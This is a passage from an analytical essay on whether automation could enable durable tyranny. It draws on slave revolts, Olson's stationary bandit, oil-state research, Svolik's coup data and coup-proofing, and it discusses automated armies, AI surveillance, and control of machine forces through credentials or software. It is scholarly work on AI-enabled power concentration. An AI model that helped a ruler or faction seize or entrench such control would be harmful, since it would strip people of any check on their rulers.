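Of the four majorities, only the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, overthrew their masters by force. Stein's *The Free Men of Colour and the Revolution in Saint Domingue, 1789-1792* gives figures, collected parish by parish shortly before the revolution, of 33,653 whites, 23,424 free people of colour (anyone free who had some African ancestry) and 425,146 slaves, or nearly thirteen slaves for every white person. Macmillan's *Revolutionary Aspirations in Saint-Domingue* describes how planters kept control by beating, maiming and executing slaves.

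The planters could not have kept control through cruelty alone. The slaves came from many African peoples, which made it hard for them to organise, and an informer who betrayed a conspiracy might win his freedom. According to *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, published by France's national library (BnF), running away, usually alone and for a short time, gave discontented slaves another outlet. The planters also had intermediaries. King, in *The Gens de Couleur*, estimates that soldiers of colour made up about two-thirds of the colony's militia units. They also made up the entire rural police, whose job was to hunt escaped slaves.

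BnF reports that historians have identified more than a hundred armed slave rebellions in the Americas, about fifteen of which involved at least a thousand slaves. Only one, in Saint-Domingue, destroyed slavery where it broke out, and slaves there had previously offered comparatively little resistance, as Geggus (1978) points out in *The British Occupation of Saint Domingue 1793-98*. Heavily outnumbered planters had ruled the colony for generations, so the slaves' great numerical advantage cannot by itself explain why the revolt that began in 1791 succeeded.

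The rulers' situation had changed. From 1789 the French Revolution set the free population against itself. Stein describes rich planters who wanted self-government under their own leadership, and poorer whites who wanted independence and an end to the planters' dominance. In October 1789 colonists forced the intendant, one of the two heads of the French administration, to return to France. By early 1790 the colony was close to anarchy, and everyone who was not white was watching closely.

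Free men of colour, some of whom owned plantations and slaves, wanted equality with whites and offered to help preserve slavery in return. Most whites refused. Free men of colour policed the colony, but whites had barred them from becoming officers and from travelling to France without special permission. In October 1790 Vincent Ogé, a coffee merchant of mixed race, raised a small army in the north. The whites defeated him and had him broken on the wheel. Stein notes that both sides said they were fighting to prevent a slave revolt. In March 1791 troops in the capital, Port-au-Prince, mutinied, and radical poor whites seized the city.

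In August 1791 tens of thousands of slaves on the northern plain rebelled. According to the encyclopedia article *Slavery in Haiti*, they destroyed 200 sugar plantations and 1,200 coffee estates. Meanwhile, free people of colour and radical whites fought each other elsewhere, each side using its own slaves as soldiers. BnF says the size of the rising and the whites' own divisions paralysed the white population. But the insurgents had few weapons, and their opponents soon drove them from the plain into part of the northern mountains, where they proved impossible to defeat. France sent 12,000 soldiers in 1792, and tropical fevers quickly ravaged them.

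In 1793 whites and free people of colour in Saint-Domingue finally joined forces, and for the first time the insurgents looked as if they might lose. Then France went to war with Britain and Spain. French reinforcements could no longer cross the Atlantic safely, and Spain invaded the colony and recruited the insurgents as soldiers. The French commissioners governing the colony, one of whom had an abolitionist past, abolished slavery in a desperate attempt to keep it French. The colony became independent as Haiti in 1804.

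The slaves in Saint-Domingue won after their rulers had split, the rulers' intermediaries had turned against them, reinforcements had failed and a foreign power had armed the rebels. We can't tell from one successful revolt which of these was indispensable. But the rebels' near-defeat in 1793 suggests that a united free population might have won even against a revolt of that size. Slaves in nearby Jamaica knew about events in Saint-Domingue, and some apparently planned their own rebellion for Christmas 1791, but the planters there kept control. Evidence from other Caribbean colonies suggests that large garrisons did much to deter revolts.

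### What automation would replace

These cases count heavily against any version of the constraint-removal argument that assumes popular consent has limited tyrants. The Spartans held Messenia for nearly three centuries, and the British held large parts of India for nearly two, without the general consent of the population. Neither needed advanced technology to compel people to work. Where the majority was divided, unarmed and unable to organise, a ruler could already do to them most of what an automated army would allow. Automation might reduce the cost of such rule, but the Indian clerks who helped Britain govern already worked for low wages.

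But the same cases support the argument if rulers are constrained by the people who carry out their rule. Members of all four minorities had to cooperate with each other and get help from outsiders. The British had to pay sepoys, respect some of their beliefs and worry constantly about their loyalty. Automated soldiers, police and clerks would do the work of such helpers, and a government that kept control of the machines would have had no mutiny to fear in 1857.

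Automation could also change who the tyrant is. Spartan citizens shared the land and voted in an assembly, and white South Africans elected their government and could dismiss it. Both regimes were tyrannical towards the majority but accountable to thousands or millions of people within the minority, who expected a share of the proceeds in return for their service. A ruler with automated forces might not need such a minority, and could subjugate it as the Spartans subjugated the helots. This has much less precedent than the oppression of a majority.

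Dependence on helpers did not necessarily make past rulers much kinder. The whites of Saint-Domingue relied on free men of colour to hunt runaways, yet they took away more of these men's rights as the group grew. The whites' dependence on them eventually helped bring down the regime, but it had done little to moderate it before then. The British in India showed more restraint, but only after a mutiny had nearly ended their rule. Rulers may realize they need people only when those people stop obeying, and before then the need does little to protect their subjects.

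Automation might also have changed how the quarrels in Saint-Domingue ended. Rival factions armed their slaves because they were short of soldiers. Spain recruited the insurgents for the same reason, and the French commissioners offered freedom partly to win them back. If each side had had enough machines to fight with, the whites might have quarrelled just as bitterly, but they would have had little reason to bargain with the slaves.

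## Rulers who did not need their subjects' labour

Spartan citizens and Caribbean planters treated the people they ruled brutally, but they needed most of them alive and working. If that need protected subjects at all, a ruler with another source of income would have less reason to spare them. The American economist Mancur Olson worked out how much protection to expect from this need. Governments funded by oil give some idea of what happens when the need weakens.

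### The stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang to the roving bandits his army suppressed, even though he also took their money. A roving bandit takes whatever he can find, so people stop producing things he might steal. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps other thieves out can collect every year. He earns more by taking only part of what people produce, because they will go on working for the rest. He also gains by forbidding anyone to kill or maim them, and by providing public goods that make them more productive. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

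Suppose a ruler's subjects would earn 100 in total if untaxed, but taxes discourage work, so that at tax rate t they earn only 100(1 − t). The ruler collects 100t(1 − t). At a rate of 20%, they earn 80 and he collects 16. At 50%, they earn 50 and he collects 25, the most he can get. At 80%, they earn 20 and he again collects 16. A ruler who cares only about revenue will therefore set the rate at 50%.

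A ruler who takes half of his subjects' income in tax gains from anything that makes them richer. If an irrigation canal costs him 1 and raises their income by 3, he gets 1.5 back, so he builds it. He will not build a canal that costs 1 and raises their income by 1.8, although the country would gain by it, because he gets only 0.9 back. Olson's general rule is that the ruler keeps spending until the last unit spent raises national income by the reciprocal of his share, which is 2 for a ruler who takes half and 3 for one who takes a third.

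Suppose that machines do most of the work, and the canal raises subjects' income by only 0.4. The ruler would get back 0.2 and lose 0.8, so he doesn't build it. For the same reason, he doesn't build schools or clinics, however much they matter to the people who use them. If his subjects pay him 25 a year, and he could earn 40 by using their land for machines, a ruler who cares only about revenue will even evict them.

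Even before automation, the threat of revolt protects subjects only weakly. Olson describes a ruler who taxes as heavily as he profitably can. He does not expect the subjects' misery to bring this ruler down, because each rebel bears the full risk of rebelling and gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so most people stay at home. He notes that resolute autocrats from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein have survived while inflicting heinous suffering.

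The protection also depends on how long the ruler expects to rule. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. This is why Olson thinks a king's subjects can sincerely wish him a long life. If automation gave a ruler a loyal machine army, he might plan decades ahead, but his subjects would no longer benefit from his patience because he would have no stake in their income.

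The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that real dictators behave like this. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power, or something more idiosyncratic, rather than revenue. A settled ruler might also resist reform because he fears that a wealthier and freer society would overthrow him. Stalin's record supports Cowen. The Soviet state depended on peasants for its grain, yet it let millions of them starve in 1932 and 1933. Needing people's labour restrains a ruler only as far as he cares about what they produce, and it protects a whole workforce much better than any part of it that he thinks he can spare.

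### Oil and the survival of dictatorships

An oilfield needs few workers, and foreigners buy most of what it produces. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government is funded largely by such income instead of by taxing its people. Rulers of these states are the nearest precedent for rulers who do not need their subjects' labour. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had traditionally had some influence over them.

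Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether this pattern was general, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its score five years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been before. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports, roughly a typical difference between countries, went with a fall of 0.49 points. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which take far more workers to produce, had no such effect. We would expect this if governments listen to people whose work they need.

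Ross also looked for the mechanism. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes tended to become more democratic, but the effect faded within two or three years, and controlling for these taxes reduced oil's apparent influence by only 17%. Controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%. Most of the relationship remained unexplained. Twelve years later, Ross (2013) reported in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that researchers still disagreed about the mechanism.

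A more basic worry is that oil states differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. When Ross tried a version of this in 2001, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he acknowledged in a footnote. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight of them and increase in nineteen, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

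Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the effect of oil changed around 1980. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, this raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil strengthens dictators by giving them money, it could not have helped them much before they received that money.

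From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70% for countries without it and 1.56% for those with it. For major producers, with oil income above $500 a person, the rate was 0.74%, against 3.51% for other countries. At those last two rates, an autocracy would have about a 31% chance of becoming democratic within fifty years if it were a major producer and an 83% chance if it were not.

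Andersen and Ross are right that data from the nineteenth century, when nobody was producing much oil, are weak evidence of what oil money does for a modern dictator. They also point out that Haber and Menaldo mostly looked at whether oil countries became more democratic over time, when they should have asked whether these countries kept up with the rest of the world. But Andersen and Ross cannot prove that the nationalisations caused the change, and the size of their estimate depends on when they assume it happened. They estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale over five years by one point if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

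Studies still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found that oil had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and political freedom. But Ross's 2013 review cites a statistical synthesis of 29 studies that found a negative effect, and reports that no country with high average oil income had successfully become democratic since 1960. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil has helped dictatorships last since about 1980, though perhaps only moderately.

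A dictatorship can also end when another dictatorship replaces it. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) distinguished this from a transition to democracy and found that oil income protected dictators mainly from rival autocrats. They explain in Good Authority's *How oil helps dictatorships survive* (2014) that it had little effect on transitions to democracy, which conflicts with Andersen and Ross's result. Oil income was also associated with higher military spending, and they think it helps dictators buy the army's support. On this account, money that frees a ruler from taxpayers extends his rule because he can use it to pay soldiers, whose cooperation he needs as much as ever.

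Even a ruler with oil revenue can depend heavily on a small workforce, as the shah of Iran did. He spent much of that revenue on his armed forces. In the last months of 1978, striking oil workers brought exports almost to a halt, and he left the country in January 1979. The strike was one part of a much wider revolution, but it cut off the income that was supposed to make him less dependent on his subjects.

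### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

The rulers of the Gulf monarchies have come close to doing without their citizens' labour. They collect little or no income tax from citizens, and foreigners do most of the work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up more than four-fifths of the population. To a ruler, migrant workers are a little like machines, since they supply labour without gaining a political voice, and he can deport them if they make trouble.

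Gulf governments have provided their citizens with public jobs, schools and health care without needing their labour, so rulers can have other reasons to look after people. This may be common among governments with oil income or other nontax revenue. In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, Morrison found that dictatorships with more nontax revenue spent more on social programmes, and that both dictatorships and democracies with such revenue were more stable.

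But some dictators don't share the money. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had had the same autocrat since that decade. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

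The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. They expect a ruler with oil money to keep it within a small circle unless he fears that people outside it could overthrow him. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970, during an armed rebellion in the south. If this explanation is right, Omanis got some of their clinics because they were able to fight, even though they had little economic leverage over the sultan.

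Norway is the usual example of a country that oil did not corrupt. When companies found its first large oilfield in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Its government has since put much of the revenue into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Ross's 2001 results also suggest that oil does less damage in richer countries. He estimated that in a country of 20 million people, a new field worth $10 billion a year would lower the country's score on the democracy scale by 0.93 points if income were $800 a person, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

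Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, whereas the Gulf monarchies built much of their modern state with oil money. The comparison suggests that a government does not become a tyranny just because it gets income its people did not earn. But Norway is a mild test of what automation might do, because oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still pay taxes, work in every other industry and serve in the police and the army. A government that tried to keep the oil money for itself would need many of them to help it, and could lose the next election even if they did.

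### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the resource curse to AI. They share Hadshar's worry that AI could take away most people's economic and political power, and they argue that AI able to do nearly all work would be more like oil than the steam engine. It would take immense capital to build, a few companies and governments would control it, and the income from it would not depend on most people's work. Those in control would then have little reason to spend money on schools, wages or welfare. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) but treats it as an unlikely extreme.

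Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to educate their people for other work, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to run its industry, army and bureaucracy. They acknowledge the case of Oman, but think a ruler who made concessions out of fear could withdraw them once the fear had passed. AI surveillance might detect a revolt early, and drones might defeat it.

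Oil rulers have had three needs that full automation might remove. They need soldiers, and many have spent oil money on keeping them loyal. They need workers, including the foreigners who keep the Gulf's cities running. They also need buyers, because they rely on oil sales to pay for other goods, and their income collapses when the price does or when other countries stop buying. A ruler with automated farms, factories and mines could make much of what he wanted at home. Every oil dictatorship so far has depended on large numbers of people somewhere, so the record doesn't show how one that did not would behave, and it probably understates the danger.

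In another respect, the analogy with oil may overstate a ruler's independence. Drago and Laine expect governments to get their money by taxing the companies that build and use AI. Such a ruler would still need taxpayers, and a few firms could bargain with him much more easily than millions of people who find it hard to act together. The history of oil suggests that this matters, since Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil protected dictators during the period when foreign companies kept most of the profits. A government might nationalise AI companies as others nationalised oilfields, but AI companies would be far more complicated to run.

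Oil therefore gives only limited support to the claim that freeing rulers from their subjects would be enough for lasting tyranny. Independence from subjects' taxes and labour has made dictatorships more durable but not safe, and rulers with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. This result does not extend easily to a ruler who also needed no soldiers, because an automated army could defeat several of the threats that protected people in oil states. Omani rebels could fight the sultan's troops, and Iranian oil workers could shut down the shah's exports. Norwegian voters would lose their protection only if someone first used such an army to ignore an election.

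## Insider coups and power-sharing among elites

A dictator with oil money can pay his soldiers well and still lose power to one of his generals. Since the Second World War, regime insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. A tyrant may therefore have less to fear from subjects who refuse to work or obey than from his own colleagues, and replacing his subjects with machines would not obviously make those colleagues less dangerous to him.

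The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), looked at the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish clearly how 303 of them fell:

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
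| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign state removed him | 16 | 5% |

Insiders still came first by a wide margin when Svolik left out leaders who had lasted less than a year.

Svolik calls every removal of a ruler by insiders a coup, whether or not the army took part. His examples include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the overthrow of Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, by officers in 1966. He counts anyone in the government or the security forces as an insider, including a colonel with one regiment. Many of these insiders had power only because troops followed them.

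Coups are also hard to separate from uprisings. When a crowd of about 100,000 turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, he ordered his forces to disperse it. The army refused to keep using force once the protests had spread, and soldiers arrested him within three days. In Madagascar in October 2025, after weeks of protests led mainly by young people, an elite army unit sided with the protesters and the president fled. The same unit had helped bring him to power in 2009, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*. A colonel then took over, which makes this a coup, but it probably would not have happened without the crowds. The 68% figure therefore exaggerates how far insiders act independently of the public.

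### Have coups become rarer?

Coups have brought down a much smaller share of dictators since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012. About half of all autocrats who left office in the 1960s and 1970s did so through coups, against less than 10% in the most recent decade of the data. The share who fell to revolts rose from 4% during the Cold War to 12% after it, and to a quarter in 2010–12, a short period that includes the Arab uprisings. These are shares of all exits, including peaceful ones, so they are not comparable with Svolik's 68%.

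A later count by the same two political scientists and Joseph Wright, quoted in Kling's *1984 finally has arrived*, found that protests unseated ten of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, or 23%. Protest has thus become a serious danger to dictators, but most of these regimes still fell in other ways.

The decline in coups may not last. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, studied how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016. Coups were the most common way, but they came in waves, with peaks in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s. According to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, Africa has had another wave since 2020, with eleven successful coups and five failed ones by December 2025. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought for several hours against forces loyal to the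 general who had seized power in 2023, but he survived (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026).

### Promises that no court will enforce

Svolik explains that dictators and their allies often fall out because no independent court can make a dictator keep his promises to them, and either side may turn to violence. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, for example, he depended on a coalition of his father's old comrades, business leaders and party officials. Such allies expect a share of power in return for their support, and the only effective way they can punish a dictator who breaks his promises is to replace him.

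A simplified bargain shows how much this sanction is worth. Suppose power is worth 100 to whoever holds it, and a rebellion by the allies would succeed with probability p. The allies get all 100 if they win and nothing if they lose, so rebelling is worth 100p to them on average. The dictator must offer them at least that much to keep them loyal, which is 40 if p is 0.4 but only 5 if p is 0.05.

Failed plotters usually lose much more than their salaries. If the allies lose 20 when a rebellion fails, rebelling is worth only 28 to them when p, the chance of success, is 0.4 (0.4 × 100 minus 0.6 × 20). When p is 0.05, it is worth minus 14, and the dictator does not have to offer them anything.

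The dictator therefore gains by lowering p, for instance by moving a general's best troops to another command. His allies should rebel before he finishes, but they may not be sure what he is doing. In the earlier case, where a failed rebellion brings no extra penalty and p is 0.4, suppose he has been paying his allies 45, a little more than he must. If he cut p to 0.3, he would pay them only 30. Allies who were certain he was about to do this would rebel at once, because rebellion is worth 40. If they think there is only a one-in-four chance, waiting is worth 41.25 (three-quarters of 45 plus a quarter of 30), so they wait. If he does cut p, they are left weaker, and he can try again.

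Svolik concludes that a dictator who gets away with several power grabs can become so powerful that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. He calls such a regime an established autocracy. If the allies can still credibly threaten the dictator, he calls it a contested autocracy. He expects established autocracies to be rare, because most dictators who try to create one provoke a rebellion by their allies first. Those who succeed tend to rule for a long time and to lose power in other ways. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

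Committees and rules can help a leader and his allies trust each other. Members of a politburo that meets regularly can see whether the leader is taking more than his share, so they are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. But Svolik argues that such rules hold only while the allies could remove the leader. In China, term limits and collective decision-making worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, whose rivals were about as strong as they were, but these rules would not have restrained Mao Zedong. Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018.

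### Did insiders restrain tyranny?

Svolik's count shows that insiders could end a dictator's rule even when he had plenty of soldiers, since the soldiers were often the ones who ended it. The count does not show that insiders made dictators treat their subjects better, and a dictator's allies mostly bargain for themselves. Svolik describes how the Honduran army won complete control over its budget and senior appointments after bringing a president to power in the 1950s, and how the Egyptian army came to run a large group of businesses. Such privileges limit the ruler's share of the proceeds, but his subjects still pay the full amount.

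Mao and Stalin give mixed evidence on whether insiders restrain a ruler. Historians of China distinguish between Mao before 1958, who listened to other interests in the party, and the later Mao, who overrode them. The Great Leap Forward, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, began in 1958, as we would expect if colleagues had held him back until then. But the Soviet famine of 1932–33 came several years before the purges that left Stalin with nobody to fear. His colleagues could still have acted against him during the famine, but this did not help the peasants. Insiders may restrain a ruler when his plans threaten them or the regime, but there is little reason to expect them to do so for people they too regard as expendable.

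### How few allies a ruler needs

A ruler's allies also compete with one another, which the simplified bargain leaves out. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues built a theory on this competition. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) summarises and criticises the theory. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate may include millions of party members and the winning coalition only a few dozen officials.

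Suppose a ruler has 100 to spend and needs ten supporters. A challenger offers to divide the 100 among ten supporters of his own, 10 each. But a supporter who deserts the ruler can't be sure of a place among the new ten. If the selectorate has twenty people, his chance is one in two, so deserting is worth 5 to him. The ruler can keep all ten loyal by paying each slightly more than 5, which leaves him almost 50. If the selectorate has a thousand people, the chance is one in a hundred and deserting is worth 0.1, so the ruler keeps almost 99.

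The theory also suggests why subjects do badly when the winning coalition is small. A ruler who needs ten supporters can give each a mansion, but one who needs five million has too many to reward that way and is better off building roads and clinics that they can all use. If automation cut the number of people a ruler needed from several thousand to a handful, he would have even less reason to provide public goods.

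But a smaller coalition can also be harder to control. If a ruler needed only three people to run his automated forces, and only six people in the country could do the job, each of the three would be much harder to replace than a party official who was one of millions.

Geddes and colleagues object that a coalition's size alone is not enough to show how far it can restrain a ruler. Ten generals who each command a garrison can threaten him in a way that ten courtiers who live off his favour cannot. The rates at which dictators lose power are consistent with this. Military regimes, where the ruler's colleagues have troops, lost their leaders most often, at roughly 16% to 20% a year, compared with about 5% for monarchies. These regimes differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that insiders' power depends heavily on what they command.

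### Choosing weak subordinates

One way to keep p low is to appoint people who would be bad at rebelling. The generals who win wars are also the best placed to seize power, so dictators have often preferred loyal but mediocre ones. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. According to *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (Kotkin, 2026), the man who planned and oversaw Russia's war against Ukraine until May 2024 was a former construction foreman who had spent time with Vladimir Putin in the Siberian wilderness.

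Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks AI could offer rulers two ways out of the trade-off. They could use it to watch subordinates closely enough to risk appointing able ones, or they could replace subordinates with it. In 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, who worked for Russian state television, ran onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has since said that some of its presenters do not exist and need neither salary nor insurance.

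Rulers may struggle to install such systems while they still depend on the people those systems would hurt. China tested a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, even though it threatened only the corrupt ones. Generals whom a ruler planned to replace with machines would likewise have strong reason to move against him before the machines arrived.

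Dictators also arrange their forces to make coups difficult, which political scientists call coup-proofing. Kotkin describes how they give security agencies overlapping duties so that the agencies watch and sabotage one another. Dictators almost always keep their bodyguards separate from the main security services, as Stalin did and Putin does. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had come to power by removing his predecessor, kept his army small and poorly equipped. Other rulers hire foreign soldiers, who have no local following. Gunitsky's examples include the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard and a foreign battalion for which Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011.

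Coup-proofing makes rival agencies waste effort fighting each other and leaves the army less able to resist an invader or a revolt. When protests spread across Tunisia in 2011, Ben Ali fled, and officers and civilians who had supported him helped to move the country towards democracy. A ruler who faces a large armed opposition needs a strong army, and Svolik argues that this gives the soldiers power over the ruler, because they could also use their weapons against him. An army of obedient machines would help such a ruler most, since it could be as strong as he liked without having ambitions of its own.

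### Why small groups of officers can win

A few hundred soldiers can overthrow a government with an army of tens of thousands. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how in his book *Seizing Power*, which Tom Davidson summarised in his interview with Filan. Singh argues that most officers care less about who rules than about avoiding a bloody fight within the army, so they want to be on the winning side. Each officer's best move depends on what he expects the others to do, so the plotters need to make everyone expect the coup to succeed.

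This is why plotters head for radio and television stations. Suppose that ninety of a country's hundred battalion commanders prefer the president and ten back the plotters. The ten seize the station and other important buildings, and announce that the army is behind them. Each of the ninety waits to hear someone object. If nobody does, he concludes that the others have gone over and keeps quiet too. His silence gives the rest another reason to keep quiet, and by evening the announcement has become true. Davidson adds that plotters may call the senior officers to a meeting, announce that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone contradicts them. An officer who privately objects sees only that nobody else is speaking up.

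Coup plotters' announcement that they have taken power has to be believable. In Benin in December 2025, armed men declared on state television that they had taken power, but the government was back in full control a day later. Singh doubts that the recent African coups spread from country to country, and thinks plotters there are drawing mainly on their own countries' long histories of military intervention. That would make sense if coups depend partly on expectations, because officers who have seen several succeed will more easily believe that the next one will.

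Singh's officers try to join the winning side, but a drone that accepts orders from whoever holds the right credentials would not, and a false broadcast would not affect it. A plotter would need to get the credentials or alter the software, and the opinions of the other ninety battalions would not matter. If most of the machines instead defaulted to inaction in a crisis, as in Davidson's example, the plotter would not even need to bluff, whereas human officers sometimes fight back, as those in Niger did.

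### Who commands the machines

Most insiders get their power from the people under them. A general can threaten a president because soldiers will follow him, and an interior minister can because police chiefs report to him. If the general's corps consisted of machines that took orders only from the president, he would have no force to rebel with. In the simplified bargain, p would fall close to zero and the president would owe him nothing. Full automation would therefore remove a large part of the insider threat, along with the threat of strikes and mutinies.

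Members of the elite would still compete for control of the machines. A president cannot direct every drone and police robot himself, so he has to decide who else can give them orders. He might divide them among three deputies, as dictators now divide control of their security agencies. But any two deputies could combine against him, and their machines, unlike soldiers, would not refuse to attack the palace. Keeping all the authority himself would protect him from his deputies, but a plotter would then need to steal only his credentials. He could have AI systems command the machines for him, but he would then have to trust the people who build and maintain those systems.

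He would also have to sleep, and would eventually fall ill. If nobody else could command his forces, they might be useless while he was unconscious. If a deputy could take over, the deputy would have a reason to kill him. Succession raises the same problem more sharply. Hafez al-Asad spent the last years of his life eliminating people who might challenge his son. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis when a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands dies. A ruler with automated forces would probably have concentrated more power than any of these dictators.

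No dictator has yet had such an army, so it is hard to say how often these rivalries would lead to a coup. The nearest precedent is established autocrats, who had already stripped their allies of independent power. Svolik's examples suggest that their inner circles rarely removed them. If a ruler with such an army were more like Stalin after the purges than a junta leader among fellow generals, he would have much less to fear from insiders than most dictators do now.

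### What a coup changes for the ruled

A coup can remove a ruler without ending the tyranny. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by its basic formal and informal rules about which group can supply leaders and influence policy. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from the same inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. When the shah of Iran fell in 1979, clerics replaced the whole ruling group, so one autocracy gave way to another.

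Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime. More than half of those regime changes produced another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. How often a regime outlasted its leader varied by type of regime. Each year about 5% of monarchies lost their ruler to something other than natural death or invasion, but only 2% fell. Military regimes lost their leaders more often, and about 13% of them collapsed each year. Where one man dominated, leader and regime tended to fall at similar rates, because little else held the regime together.

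The figures depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve and colleagues set a lower threshold than Geddes and colleagues. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, including democracies, compared with 487 in the Geddes dataset. They count a new regime in Iran from the 1953 coup, which removed an elected prime minister and left the shah as a personal ruler, while Geddes and colleagues count a single regime from 1925 to 1979. Under the broader definition, coups more often count as regime changes, but the new regime may be no less harsh than the old one.

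Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that from 1946 to 2012 revolts led to democracy 45% of the time and successful coups only 10%. Coup leaders often come to power with public support, but Yekple and Mitkov (2026) observe in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* that Africans who welcome a coup usually want the generals to remove a bad leader and then return to barracks, while the generals often want to stay in power.

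Automation would probably make coups even less useful to subjects. Officers who take over a human army may need popular support because their troops may doubt the new leader. Someone who seized command of an automated army would control all of it at once, and the machines would enforce his rule just as they had enforced his predecessor's. The Tunisian officers and officials who turned away from Ben Ali could side with protesters across the country. If machines could clear the streets, insiders who quarrelled with a ruler would gain less by siding with the public.

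Insider rivalry might still help subjects in one way, because dictators are safer when they lose power to a democracy than to a rival. Geddes and colleagues found that when military regimes collapsed, 63% of dictators escaped exile, prison and death if a democracy followed, but only 37% did if another autocracy followed. The figures were 80% and 36% for dictators who had ruled through a party, and 36% and 16% for those who had ruled personally, so most personal rulers were exiled, imprisoned or killed even when democracy followed. An automated ruler who no longer feared his people might still fear his deputies enough to prefer an election to a coup, provided he could trust the winners to leave him alone.

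## Dependence on whoever controls the AI systems

Automation might shift a ruler's dependence to the people who build and maintain his AI systems instead of ending it. Similarly, many rulers have replaced subjects they distrusted with guards who seemed to owe them everything, and some of those guards went on to choose the next ruler.

### Guards who seemed safe

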